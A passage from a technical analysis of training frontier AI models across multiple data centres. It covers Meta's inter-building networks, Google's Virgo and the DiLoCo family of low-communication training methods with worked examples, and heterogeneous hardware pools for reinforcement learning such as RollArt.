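The links out of a building are still much slower than those inside it. Meta gives a typical oversubscription of about 4.5 to 1, so the building's GPUs could together send 4.5 times as much data as the links to BAG can carry. If they all send at once, a GPU with an 800-gigabit connection gets about 180 gigabits per second, roughly a fortieth of its rate within the rack. At 180 gigabits per second each, about 90,000 GPUs could share a 16-petabit link.

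Distance also affects the choice of switch. When a switch is about to run out of memory, it signals the sender to pause, but data keeps arriving for a full round trip, while the signal travels to the sender and the packets already in the fibre reach the switch. Hardwareluxx reports that BAG connects some buildings more than 100 kilometres apart. A round trip over that distance takes a millisecond, during which one 800-gigabit port can receive 100 megabytes. Meta therefore uses switches with large buffers for the long links.

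In *Meta superintelligence leadership compute talent and data*, SemiAnalysis believes Meta is putting all the Prometheus sites on one such network. That would allow training across the whole cluster, but a shared network can also serve many separate jobs.

### Whether one run spans the buildings

In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Meta's clearest account of a single run across buildings, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) write that a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs "inevitably spans" several buildings. In their network, messages take seven times as long between racks in the same zone of a building as within a rack, and 30 times as long between buildings. They therefore keep each copy of the model in one zone or building and spread 10 to 20 copies over the cluster. The copies exchange gradients in a ring while the backward pass is still running.

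A rough calculation suggests that the slower links between buildings are fast enough. Suppose 98,000 GPUs train 16 copies of a model with 2 trillion parameters. Each copy runs on about 6,100 GPUs, and each GPU sends about 1.2 gigabytes per training step. With a 400-gigabit connection and the network's oversubscription of 2.8 to 1, the transfer takes about 70 milliseconds when every GPU sends at once. Steps in Meta's runs took about 20 seconds on average, so the transfer would add less than 0.5 per cent to each step even if none of it overlapped with computation.

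Salpekar and colleagues tested their system on 98,000 GPUs. The test is good evidence that training can span buildings at that scale, although it measured how quickly the system recovers from failures and did not train a model to completion. The system also relaxes strict synchrony after a failure by letting the healthy copies of the model keep training while the failed one restarts.

How Meta trained its newest models is less clear. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models* quotes the company as saying it trained both models, released in October 2026, at its "gigawatt-scale" Prometheus data centre. Epoch AI estimates that Prometheus had less than half a gigawatt at the time, and only 368 megawatts for most of the year, so the training used much less than the planned capacity.

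According to Hardwareluxx's account of Meta's October description, the training software keeps the most urgent traffic inside the local networks and uses the slower links to train across several buildings. ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* adds that Meta runs several copies of the model in parallel, so that a fault affects only one copy, and keeps eight of every 72 GPUs as spares. This design closely resembles Salpekar and colleagues' system. The Muse Wonder run therefore probably spanned several buildings, but neither account gives the number of buildings or GPUs.

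There is less evidence that a single run has mixed chip generations. Meta describes GB200s and GB300s on the same network, but each generation could be running its own jobs. A developer could mix generations in one run by dividing the batch according to speed, as Epoch AI's design does for sites of different sizes. Judging by the chips' MLPerf times, a GB200 building would get about 70 per cent as many tokens as a GB300 building with the same number of chips.

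### Google's Virgo and Microsoft's Fairwater

Google announced its Virgo network in April 2026. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) explains that training has outgrown the power and space of a single data centre, and that Google now wants to treat a whole campus as one computer. Virgo can connect 134,000 of Google's TPU 8t chips and carry 47 petabits per second between the two halves of the network. It has only two layers of switches, which shortens the path between chips. The switches are divided into several independent sets, so a fault in one set does not stop the others.

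Siman-Tov and Singh say that Jupiter, a separate Google network that also connects the chips to storage, carries the traffic for training runs across several sites. Google Cloud says it can join more than a million TPUs at several sites into one training cluster, but it does not tie that number to a completed run. It also says that Virgo can extend across data centres, so the boundary between Virgo and Jupiter is unclear.

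Google's multi-site training runs have used fewer chips than the million it now says it can connect. Gemini Ultra was trained across several data centres in 2023, and Epoch AI says that Google also split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings. From the likely amount of computation, Epoch estimates that Gemini 2.5 used between 2 and 20 pods of 8,960 chips, probably in two to four buildings. At most, that is about 180,000 chips, less than a fifth of the million.

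Microsoft has had similar plans for years. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure CTO claims distribution of AI training is needed* reports that Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, called it inevitable that training would spread across data centres, and perhaps across regions. He also suggested the sites would have to be fairly close together. Microsoft has since set out to connect its large AI data centres over a wide-area network for training across distant regions.

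OpenAI already uses supercomputers at Microsoft's largest AI data centres, which Microsoft calls Fairwater, so at least some of this hardware is running. Epoch AI says the Fairwater site in Wisconsin is due to grow to several gigawatts, which fits its forecast that companies will enlarge single sites before they depend on links between them. Microsoft says it aims to train across regions, but that does not show that any frontier model has yet trained across Fairwater sites.

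### Training over long distances

The longest distance in these examples is 1,000 kilometres, between two data centres where Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model in a test reported by Epoch AI. Each site would send 680 gigabytes per update by the ring formula, assuming gradients of two bytes per parameter, and a signal would take 10 milliseconds to make the round trip. Neither is a serious obstacle if a step takes several seconds. However, the test used only two sites, while Epoch AI's design has 23.

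*ScaleAcross* (2026), a paper on networks for training across data centres, finds that earlier research on distributed training mostly did not examine how to design the network between sites for frequent synchronisation. Delay and bandwidth are easy to calculate, but congestion and lost packets depend on how the network behaves in use. Researchers from Ohio State University warn in Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that such problems can keep two large clusters from working like one, even over a fast link.

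Epoch AI's estimate assumes a transmission error rate at which about one packet per exchange needs resending, which adds roughly a millisecond. The estimate does not cover a congested link or a cut cable. If a cable in the ring breaks, the remaining links carry its traffic the long way round, and every site waits longer at each update until the cable is repaired.

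## The case for groups of chips that synchronise rarely

Sites that synchronise at every update need very fast links and have to wait for one another. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, reduces both problems. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model for dozens or hundreds of steps before the learners combine their results. The copies diverge during those steps, so the case for DiLoCo depends on experiments that compare its models with those trained using data parallelism.

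### How DiLoCo combines its learners

*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the idea comes from federated learning, in which many consumer devices train a shared model on data that stays on each device. In the simplest version, each device trains for a while and a server averages the resulting weights. DiLoCo applies this to a few large groups of chips and replaces the plain average with a second optimiser.

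Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, set out the procedure. All M learners start from the same weights, θ. Each trains for H steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary "inner" optimiser. Learner m then subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with, and the learners average these differences:

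Δₘ = θ(old) − θₘ

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M

An "outer" optimiser treats this average as a gradient and uses it to update the old weights. All the learners then continue from the result. The outer optimiser usually has Nesterov momentum, which means that it keeps a running total, v, of past changes and moves further in directions that several rounds agree on. With a learning rate η and a momentum setting μ, a common form is:

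v(new) = μ × v(old) + Δ

θ(new) = θ(old) − η × (Δ + μ × v(new))

Suppose a model has only two weights, both starting at 1.00, and two learners train it with η = 0.4 and μ = 0.9. After H steps, learner A has moved the weights to 0.90 and 0.95, and learner B has moved them to 0.80 and 1.05. The differences for the first weight are 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.15. The running total is also 0.15, so the new weight is 1.00 − 0.4 × (0.15 + 0.9 × 0.15) = 0.886. The differences for the second weight are 0.05 and −0.05, which cancel, so that weight stays at 1.00.

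In the next round, one learner moves the first weight from 0.886 to 0.846, and the other moves it from 0.886 to 0.786. The average difference is 0.07, which raises the running total to 0.205, and the new weight is 0.784. A plain average would have given 0.816. Momentum carried the weight further because both rounds moved it in the same direction.

Charles and colleagues point out that the averaged difference is generally not the gradient of any function, so the method lacks a complete theoretical justification. It works in practice, however, and cuts total traffic by a factor of H. In their tests with H between 1 and 300, synchronising at every step (H = 1) gave the worst results. Above H = 1, the loss rose with H, but less for larger models. The developer also has to tune an outer learning rate. Its best value depends on the number of learners and on H, but hardly at all on model size, so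 the developer can save compute by tuning it on a small model.

### Streaming DiLoCo

In the original method, the learners communicate rarely but send the whole model at once, and their chips wait until the exchange finishes. The links therefore need to be as fast as before, even though they are idle most of the time. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) made three changes in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*.

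Streaming DiLoCo splits the model into fragments of three layers each and staggers their exchanges. For example, with two fragments and 100 steps of local training between exchanges of each fragment (H = 100), the learners exchange one fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. A model with 24 layers has eight fragments, so staggering cuts the peak traffic to an eighth.

The researchers also let the learners keep training while a fragment is in transit. By the time the combined version arrives, each learner's version has changed, so the learner blends the two. Delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 per cent, but they recommend no more than five because longer delays barely improve chip utilisation.

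The third change was to send each number in 4 bits, one for its sign and three for its rough size. The learners still use full precision to add up the numbers they receive.

In the longest test, the researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. Data parallelism exchanged 4,418 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11, and both reached a loss of 2.45. The 400-fold reduction comes from exchanging each fragment once every 100 steps and sending a quarter as many bits each time. The researchers estimated that training over a link of 1 gigabit per second would take 1,097 hours with data parallelism and 8.75 hours with Streaming DiLoCo. With unlimited bandwidth, either method would take 6.75 hours.

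A larger model does not necessarily need faster links, because each step takes longer and leaves more time to send data. In simulations of models with 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo needed 1 to 5 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95 per cent of the time, while data parallelism needed 100 to 300.

DiLoCo takes more memory. With the usual inner optimiser, a chip stores three numbers for every parameter, and DiLoCo adds two more, the old weight and the outer momentum. The streaming version can keep nearly all of these extra numbers in CPU memory, because it needs them for only one fragment at a time.

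The three changes also depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) re-implemented only the overlap, without the fragments. No code had been released, so it confirmed the details with the method's inventors. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model diverged after about 900 steps, and after about 500 with the published Streaming DiLoCo settings. The paper concludes that the fragments are crucial for stability. It did not test the complete method, so it does not contradict the published results, but a developer who adopts only part of Streaming DiLoCo cannot count on them.

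### Decoupled DiLoCo

Learners in Streaming DiLoCo still have to reach the same step at about the same time, so a slow or broken one holds up the rest. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes the original DiLoCo as "brittle to stragglers" for the same reason. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (April 2026), the Decoupled DiLoCo Team at Google describe a system that removes this requirement, so learners never wait for one another.

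A central synchroniser holds the shared version of the weights and runs the outer optimiser. It needs little computing power, so it runs on ordinary CPUs, with one part for each learner. The learners communicate directly only when one needs a fresh copy of the model after a long failure.

Each learner repeats the same loop:

1. It takes a training step on its own data.
2. It reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
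3. It copies its new weights into CPU memory, where the synchroniser can collect a fragment while the chips continue training.
4. If a combined fragment has arrived, it overwrites its own version and resets the counters for that fragment.

In the published tests, the model has 24 fragments. The learners exchange one at each step, so each fragment is exchanged every 24 steps, and the combined version arrives two steps after the exchange begins. Overwriting discards the changes a learner made to that fragment in the meantime, roughly two steps' worth in every 24. Streaming DiLoCo could keep some of these changes by blending, but the team found that overwriting works better with more learners.

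When a fragment is due, the synchroniser waits until a minimum number of learners, called the quorum, have reported. It then collects the fragment from every learner that has reported, merges the versions, applies the outer optimiser and sends out the result. A missing learner gets a weight of zero. The team usually ran eight learners with a quorum of one, so a single working learner could keep the run going.

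With such a low quorum, the synchroniser might often merge the work of only one learner. It therefore waits a little longer, for what the team calls a grace window, if it can do so without delaying the learners. The time available is:

slack = (steps of overlap × time per step) − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronise)

Suppose a step takes 10 seconds, the exchange can overlap with two steps, reaching a quorum takes 3 seconds and synchronising takes 9. That leaves 20 − (3 + 9) = 8 seconds of slack. With a safety factor of one half, the synchroniser has a grace window of up to 4 seconds to wait for more learners, while all learners continue training. In a test with learners of unequal speed, the grace window raised the average score on text benchmarks from 51.4 to 55.3.

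The learners may have done different amounts of work by the time the synchroniser merges their fragments. It weights each one by:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken)

The second factor is the average number of tokens per step. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, so the formula gives more weight to learners that processed their tokens in fewer, larger steps. Suppose learner A takes 24 steps of a million tokens each. Learner B is slow and takes only 12. Learner C has lost half its chips, so it takes 24 steps of half a million tokens. The weights of A, B and C are in the ratio 24 to 12 to 6, so B counts twice as much as C even though both processed 12 million tokens.

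The team also found that averaging shortens the learners' changes, because they are almost at right angles to one another. With eight learners, the average is only about 35 per cent of the typical length of a single change, and it keeps shrinking as learners are added. The team's solution, radial-directional averaging, averages the lengths and directions separately and then gives the average direction the average length. With 16 learners and a 2-billion-parameter model, using it for everything except the token embeddings raised the average text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the average vision score from 28.2 to 33.6.

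Decoupled DiLoCo resembles Google's 2012 DistBelief system, which also had a central store of weights and workers that did not wait for one another. But in that kind of asynchronous training, the server may apply a gradient to newer weights than the ones the worker used to compute it. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each learner applies a gradient to the same weights it used to compute that gradient, and only the accumulated change reaches the other learners late. This probably helps explain why Decoupled DiLoCo is more stable.

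The system also partly addresses the objection that synchronous training is easier to debug. Timing determines which learners take part in a merge, so two runs with the same data will differ. The team therefore records the order of events so that it can replay a run bit for bit. A developer can then reproduce a sudden rise in the loss, although it may still be hard to tell whether bad data or drift between learners caused it.

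### Why the links can be 200 times slower

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the system, reports that training across eight data centres needs 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth with Decoupled DiLoCo and 198 with data parallelism. Both figures come from a simulation, described in the team's appendix, in which the model has 5 billion parameters, each step takes one second, and the chips must spend 95 per cent of their time computing.

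At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients total 80 gigabits. In a ring of eight sites, each site sends 1.75 times that amount, or 140 gigabits, per step. Data parallelism can overlap only part of this transfer with computation, so the link has to carry it in less than a second. In the simulation, this requires a bandwidth of 198 gigabits per second.

Decoupled DiLoCo sends one of 24 fragments at each step, or about 5.8 gigabits, and each exchange can take up to two steps. This requires about 2.9 gigabits per second, compared with 3.3 in the simulation. Sending 4 bits per number instead of 16 reduces this to 0.84 gigabits per second.

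The total saving is about 236-fold. A factor of 24 comes from the fragments, about 2.5 from having more time to send, and almost four from compression. Developers can also compress ordinary gradients, so the 60-fold saving without compression is a better measure of what the new schedule contributes.

Compression to 4 bits seems to reduce quality only slightly. In a 2-billion-parameter model, it raised the loss by 0.09 per cent and lowered the average text score from 55.4 to 55.3. The vision average fell from 36.6 to 34.4, but about half of that drop came from one benchmark whose scores vary widely between similar runs. Compression to 2 bits raised the loss by 32 per cent. The 16-bit scores here match those in the team's tests with simulated failures, so the main quality results probably come from uncompressed exchanges. In the simulation, those exchanges would need 3.3 gigabits per second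 instead of 0.84.

By the same arithmetic, each of the 24 fragments of the trillion-parameter model, trained on eight sites with ten-second steps, takes up 83 gigabytes. Each learner therefore needs about 67 gigabits per second to send a fragment to the synchroniser and the same again to receive the result. If the parts of the synchroniser sit at the eight sites and combine their fragments in a ring, the links between sites must carry about 117 gigabits per second each way. The synchronised version of this run needed about 28 terabits per second, or 240 times as much, to keep its delay to 3 per cent. A single GB300 has an 800-gigabit connection, which is several times the capacity a whole site needs for its DiLoCo traffic.

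The team also tested real links by training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States: three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. Douillard says the links between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet connections between data centres can provide. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight learners in one place.

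According to Douillard, this was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team call their comparison "somewhat contrived" because they ran data parallelism on the same slow links, whereas a real synchronised run would use much faster links. The test is good evidence that the learners can hide their communication over long distances, but the team's account covers only speed, not the quality of the finished model.

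### Quality compared with data parallelism

To test quality, the team trained versions of Google's Gemma 4 models on text and images. Most comparisons use eight learners. The table gives average benchmark scores for runs without simulated failures, with data parallelism first and Decoupled DiLoCo second.

| Model | Training tokens | Text | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 2B parameters | 26 billion | 55.1 / 54.4 | 38.2 / 37.6 |
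| Dense, 2B parameters | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 / 64.9 | 50.6 / 52.1 |
| Dense, 5B parameters | 72 billion | 62.5 / 62.8 | 49.3 / 47.2 |
| Dense, 5B parameters | 1 trillion | 70.1 / 69.8 | 58.7 / 58.8 |
| Dense, 9B parameters | 141 billion | 67.8 / 68.0 | 56.2 / 55.3 |
| Mixture of experts, 2.8B active | 170 billion | 68.4 / 67.9 | 54.9 / 55.1 |

The team also trained a larger mixture-of-experts model, with 3.8 billion active parameters, on 233 billion tokens and again found comparable scores. Training such models normally includes a penalty that stops the router from sending too many tokens to the same experts, and each learner can apply it only to its own tokens. The learners might therefore have settled on different ways of dividing the work among the experts, but any such differences did not noticeably lower the scores.

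Google's announcement gives a single average of 64.1 per cent for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4 for data parallelism, but not the size of the model. The numbers probably come from the 5-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens, whose text and vision scores average 64.4 for data parallelism and 64.2 for Decoupled DiLoCo with simulated failures.

Differences of less than a point mean little here. The team tried three ways of cutting a 2-billion-parameter model into fragments and considered the results comparable, yet the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, ranged from 55.8 to 61.6. A swing that large on one benchmark could easily produce a 0.3-point advantage in an average of seven.

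The team then gave three of the 5-billion-parameter models the same further training to check whether the method had caused damage that was harder to see. One had been trained with data parallelism and two with Decoupled DiLoCo, one of them with simulated failures. Both Decoupled DiLoCo models did better on school mathematics, scoring 35.4 without failures and 28.7 with them, against 23.8 for data parallelism. The gap between the two Decoupled DiLoCo scores again suggests a lot of noise. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, those models scored 18.6 and 18.3, against 21.4 for data parallelism. Both were about three points lower, so the comparison needs repeating with several runs of each kind.

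### Whether the gap narrows with scale

The Decoupled DiLoCo Team write that their method improves relative to data parallelism as models grow. If so, it would work best for developers of the largest models, who most need it. The table only weakly supports this claim. On text, Decoupled DiLoCo goes from 0.7 points behind data parallelism at 2 billion parameters to 0.2 points ahead at 9 billion, but with BoolQ excluded it is 0.2 to 0.3 points behind at all three sizes. On vision, it is behind by 0.6, 2.1 and 0.9 points, with no consistent trend.

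The results for longer training are more encouraging. The 2-billion-parameter model was behind on both text and vision after 26 billion tokens, but ahead on both after 1.3 trillion. This matters because developers often train models on far more data than the minimum for their size. But this result comes from one small model, and the 5-billion-parameter model had no such lead after a trillion tokens.

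Charles and colleagues provide a better test, using the earlier, synchronous DiLoCo. They trained models of seven sizes up to 2.4 billion parameters, searched for the best settings at each size, and used the results to choose settings for models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. The table shows how far DiLoCo's loss was above (+) or below (−) that of data parallelism, with H = 30 and 20 training tokens per parameter.

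| Parameters | 1 learner | 2 learners | 4 learners | 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.22% | −0.18% | +0.18% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | −0.19% | +0.29% | Not tested |

The gap narrows steadily up to 2.4 billion parameters for every number of learners. With two learners, DiLoCo moves ahead and stays ahead at 10 billion. With four, the gap stops narrowing and is slightly wider at 10 billion than at 4 billion.

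Loss falls very slowly as models grow, so even these small percentage differences in loss correspond to large differences in computation. On the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to data parallelism, closing a gap of 1.1 per cent takes about 25 per cent more computation, and closing a gap of 0.29 per cent takes about 6 per cent more.

Charles and colleagues also fitted a curve for each number of learners. DiLoCo and data parallelism should be equally good where their curves cross, which is at about 4 billion parameters for four learners and about 10 billion for eight. Based on these curves, four learners should have had a loss about 0.4 per cent below data parallelism at 10 billion parameters, but their actual loss was 0.29 per cent above it.

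The curves are not accurate enough for this to refute the claim. Curves fitted only to the smaller models mispredicted the losses of the 2.4-billion-parameter models by about 1 per cent, which is more than the gaps in question. At 10 billion parameters, two ways of choosing settings for the same one-learner method gave losses that differed by 0.8 per cent. The four-learner result could therefore reflect poor settings rather than a limit of the method.

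The one-learner results also provide a stronger baseline than data parallelism. A single learner saves no communication, since all the chips still average their gradients at every step. It beats data parallelism only because the outer optimiser improves training, and the owner of a uniform cluster could use that optimiser too. At 2.4 billion parameters, eight learners are about 1.5 per cent worse than one learner, compared with 1.1 per cent worse than data parallelism. At 10 billion, two learners match one, so splitting the run in two does not appear to make the model worse at that size.

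Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo also tolerates much larger batches than data parallelism, so a developer can use more chips at once. By their fitted curves, the best batch size for a 10-billion-parameter model with four learners is about 4.6 times the best for data parallelism. Each learner then gets about as many tokens per step as the whole uniform cluster would have used, and the run needs less than a quarter as many steps. If the pattern holds for models thousands of times larger, it would ease the most serious uncertainty in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, which was the critical batch size.

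### Results from outside Google and the distance to frontier models

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues say that other groups have reproduced DiLoCo several times and used it to train models with up to 10 billion parameters. However, the Decoupled DiLoCo Team cite a 2025 paper by Acker and colleagues, who found that their version of DiLoCo was worse than data parallelism even in pre-training. The team interpret this to mean that later training does not repair a gap left by pre-training, so the method has to match data parallelism from the start.

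*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* accepts that DiLoCo can match data parallelism, but argues that its savings "come at the cost of aggregation quality". This fits Charles and colleagues' finding that loss rises with the number of learners at almost every model size. Radial-directional averaging is one attempt to improve aggregation. It helped most with 16 learners, where plain averaging had done worst.

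The largest model using these methods that the Decoupled DiLoCo Team mention is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that an outside group trained over the internet. That run is relevant mainly to who can take part in training. Google's comparisons with data parallelism go up to only 10 billion parameters. For larger models, Charles and colleagues simulated only the bandwidth needed. In their simulation, a model like the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 would need 2 gigabits per second to keep its chips computing half the time with H = 100, compared with 126.5 gigabits per second with data parallelism.

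Frontier models are even further ahead in computation than in parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens used about 3 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, roughly 16,000 times as many. Trends measured on small models often hold across gaps this large, but the trend for four learners is already unclear at 10 billion parameters.

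### When rare synchronisation is worth its cost

Cheaper links alone are a weak reason for a frontier developer to accept this uncertainty. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, the network would cost about $4 billion, including optical transceivers, compared with $240 billion for the buildings and racks. The four-learner result at 10 billion parameters suggests that rare synchronisation could increase the computation needed by 6 per cent. If it did, the developer would need about $14 billion more of buildings and racks to finish the run in the same time. If training with two learners needs no extra computation, splitting the cluster in two would save money, but only a small share of the total cost.

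The case is stronger when there is no fast network between the sites. A developer may have spare chips at several sites for only a few months, too short a time to lay new fibre, but could use them as extra learners over existing links. Each site would still need its own fast network to connect the chips within its learner.

The largest potential saving is in waiting time. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, Decoupled DiLoCo spent 88 per cent of cluster time on useful steps, against 58 per cent for a data-parallel system that could drop broken chips and continue. If the difference in real clusters were close to this, it would easily outweigh a 6 per cent penalty in computation.

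## The case for separate pools of specialised hardware

Decoupled DiLoCo cuts the time that groups of chips spend waiting when they all do the same job. Reinforcement learning combines several jobs that need different hardware. Updating the parameters mostly takes arithmetic and fast links, while generating rollouts mostly takes memory bandwidth. When a model learns agentic tasks such as fixing software bugs, each rollout also needs a test environment, which runs on ordinary processors (CPUs). Scoring takes a burst of computing when rollouts finish and almost none in between. A uniform cluster uses the same expensive chips for most of this work.

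In *ROLLART*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on software-engineering tasks using 32 identical GPUs. A training step took 366 seconds on average. Generating text took 54 per cent of that time, updating the model 23 per cent and starting the test environments 15 per cent. When some environments failed, the average step took 513 seconds, and starting environments took 78 per cent of the rollout phase. Four GPUs reserved for a scoring model were busy only 7.4 per cent of the time.

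The RollArt system gives each job its own pool. It trains on Nvidia H800 GPUs, generates most rollouts on H20 GPUs and runs the environments on CPU clusters. Scoring runs on a "serverless" cloud service, which starts programs on demand and shuts them down afterwards.

### Why training and generation favour different chips

The H800 and H20 have nearly opposite strengths:

| | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
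| Arithmetic, trillion operations per second | 989.5 | 148 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 4 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 96 |
| Relative cost | 2.85 | 1 |

For the same money, H800s provide 2.3 times as much arithmetic and H20s 3.4 times as much memory bandwidth.

Each parameter usually takes up two bytes, and a chip uses it for about two operations per token. If the chip generates 100 rollouts at once, it does about 100 operations for every byte it reads. An H800 can do 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it would have to generate about 295 rollouts at once to use all its arithmetic capacity. An H20 would need only 37. Both numbers are underestimates, because the chip must also read each rollout's key-value cache, a separate record of the text so far.

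But generation also includes processing the prompt, which the model does many tokens at a time. This needs arithmetic more than bandwidth, and an agent has new material to process after every action. Gao and colleagues compared two H800s with six H20s, which cost about the same. On FrozenLake, a game that takes 20 to 100 turns, the H800s needed as little as 53 per cent of the H20s' time. On mathematics problems with fewer than five turns and long chains of reasoning, the H20s needed 49 to 79 per cent of the H800s' time. RollArt therefore uses H20s for generation by default, but lets developers send particular kinds of task to H800s.

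### One rollout through the four pools

Suppose the task is to fix a bug. A CPU server starts a container with the faulty code and its tests, and sends a description of the problem to the generation pool. The model there writes a command, perhaps to open a file. The CPU server runs the command and returns the output, which the model uses to write the next one. On SWE-bench, a standard set of such tasks, this exchange takes 30 to 50 turns. RollArt then sends the finished rollout to the scoring service and puts the scored result in a buffer. Once the buffer holds a full batch, the training pool collects it and updates the model.

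Every rollout moves through these stages at its own pace. In simpler systems, the whole batch waits for the slowest environment before the model writes its next commands. Gao and colleagues compared the two approaches by adding random delays that averaged 10 seconds per turn. Letting rollouts proceed independently made steps 1.23 times as fast when the delays were nearly equal, and 2.27 times as fast when they varied widely.

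The pools exchange little data for each rollout. The largest transfer between an environment and a generator was 2.7 megabytes, and the average delay was 0.02 seconds. A new set of weights is thousands of times larger. When each batch is ready, RollArt briefly pauses the generators and loads the latest weights. The generators then rebuild their key-value caches, which were computed with the old weights, and continue their unfinished rollouts while the training pool starts on the batch.

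### How asynchronous training removes the wait

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the next update must wait for the longest rollout in the batch. A presentation of *AReaL*, another training system, gives the example of a batch in which most rollouts take ten minutes and one takes two hours, so a GPU that finishes after ten minutes sits idle for the other 110. Similar differences occur in practice. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest 1 per cent of answers at the Chinese company Meituan were more than ten times the median length.

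Extra chips do not solve this problem, because the model generates each rollout one token after another. They can also make generation less efficient. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo et al., 2025) found that doubling the number of rollouts an H100 generated at once, up to 128, almost doubled its tokens per second when running a 7-billion-parameter model. Spreading the same batch over twice as many GPUs halves the number of rollouts on each, so each GPU generates tokens at little more than half its former rate.

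Asynchronous systems start new rollouts whenever old ones finish, and the trainer trains on whichever are ready. Generation and training run at the same time, so they need separate chips. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes one such system and reports that it will not start a fully asynchronous run if generation and training share GPUs.

However, separate pools can help even when they use the same kind of chip. PipelineRL used H100s throughout, as did Meta's system in *LlamaRL* (2025). Meta could still split the model differently for training and generation. In its example, training a 405-billion-parameter model spreads each layer over 32 GPUs to fit everything in memory. A generator stores no gradients or optimiser data and can use lower-precision weights, so it can spread the model over fewer GPUs and spend less time on communication.

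### How much of RollArt's gain comes from the hardware

Gao and colleagues ran their main tests on 96 H800s and 32 H20s, using 32 of the H800s for training and all other GPUs for rollouts. The models had 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. The competing systems ran on 128 H800s, which cost about 20 per cent more. Each row of the table shows the gain in throughput over the row above.

| System | Gain over the previous system |
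|---|---|
| Basic synchronous training | – |
| Environments and scoring run independently, scoring moves to the cloud | 1.40 to 2.40 times |
| Training overlaps with the next round of rollouts | 1.31 to 1.47 times |
| AReaL's more flexible overlap | 1.03 to 1.06 times |
| RollArt, with matched hardware and stricter limits on old rollouts | 1.22 to 1.36 times |

Most of the improvement comes from removing waits, which a developer could also do with identical chips. The researchers reimplemented the competing systems within RollArt's code. This makes the comparison fairer in some ways, but they may have tuned their own system more carefully than the others.

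A separate test isolated the effect of hardware by comparing three generation pools of equal cost. A mix of 64 H800s and 24 H20s completed steps 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as 72 H800s, and 1.30 to 1.68 times as fast as 208 H20s. The H20-only pool was slowest, despite its chips' high memory bandwidth, because agents do so much reading. Nvidia designed both chips for the Chinese market under US export limits, which sharply reduced the H20's arithmetic speed, so developers who can buy any chip may face a different trade-off.

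Moving the scoring model to the cloud cut the average rollout phase from 158 seconds to 77, but this result needs similar caution because the move also freed four GPUs, which doubled the number generating rollouts. The cloud service used GPUs only when there was something to score, so its GPUs were 88 per cent busy, compared with 6 per cent for the reserved ones. The main advantage is that several jobs can share a scoring service, so a developer with only one job would save less.

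### What staleness does to learning

Staleness matters because of how the trainer turns scores into updates. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem, and one scores 1 while the others score 0. The average score is 0.25, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.25. The update makes the tokens in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. GRPO, a widely used method, compares attempts in groups like this.

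The calculation assumes that the attempts are typical of the model now being trained. An older model may have written some tokens much more or less often, so the trainer corrects for the difference. In *LlamaRL*, the contribution of each token to the update is:

min(π / μ, ρ) × A × ∇ log π

Here μ is the probability that the generator gave the token, π is the probability that the current model gives it, and A is the advantage. The last term, ∇ log π, is the direction of parameter change that makes the token more likely. If the probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.25, the ratio π/μ is 2.5, and the token is weighted 2.5 times as heavily. If it has risen from 0.01 to 0.30, the ratio is 30, and a few such tokens could dominate the update. The trainer therefore caps the ratio at ρ. Meta found that caps between 2 and 10 generally worked well. A higher cap corrects more accurately but makes the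 updates noisier.

Even a perfect correction loses information. Piché and colleagues measure the loss with the effective sample size, which compares N weighted samples with fresh ones:

effective share = (sum of the weights)² / (N × sum of the squared weights)

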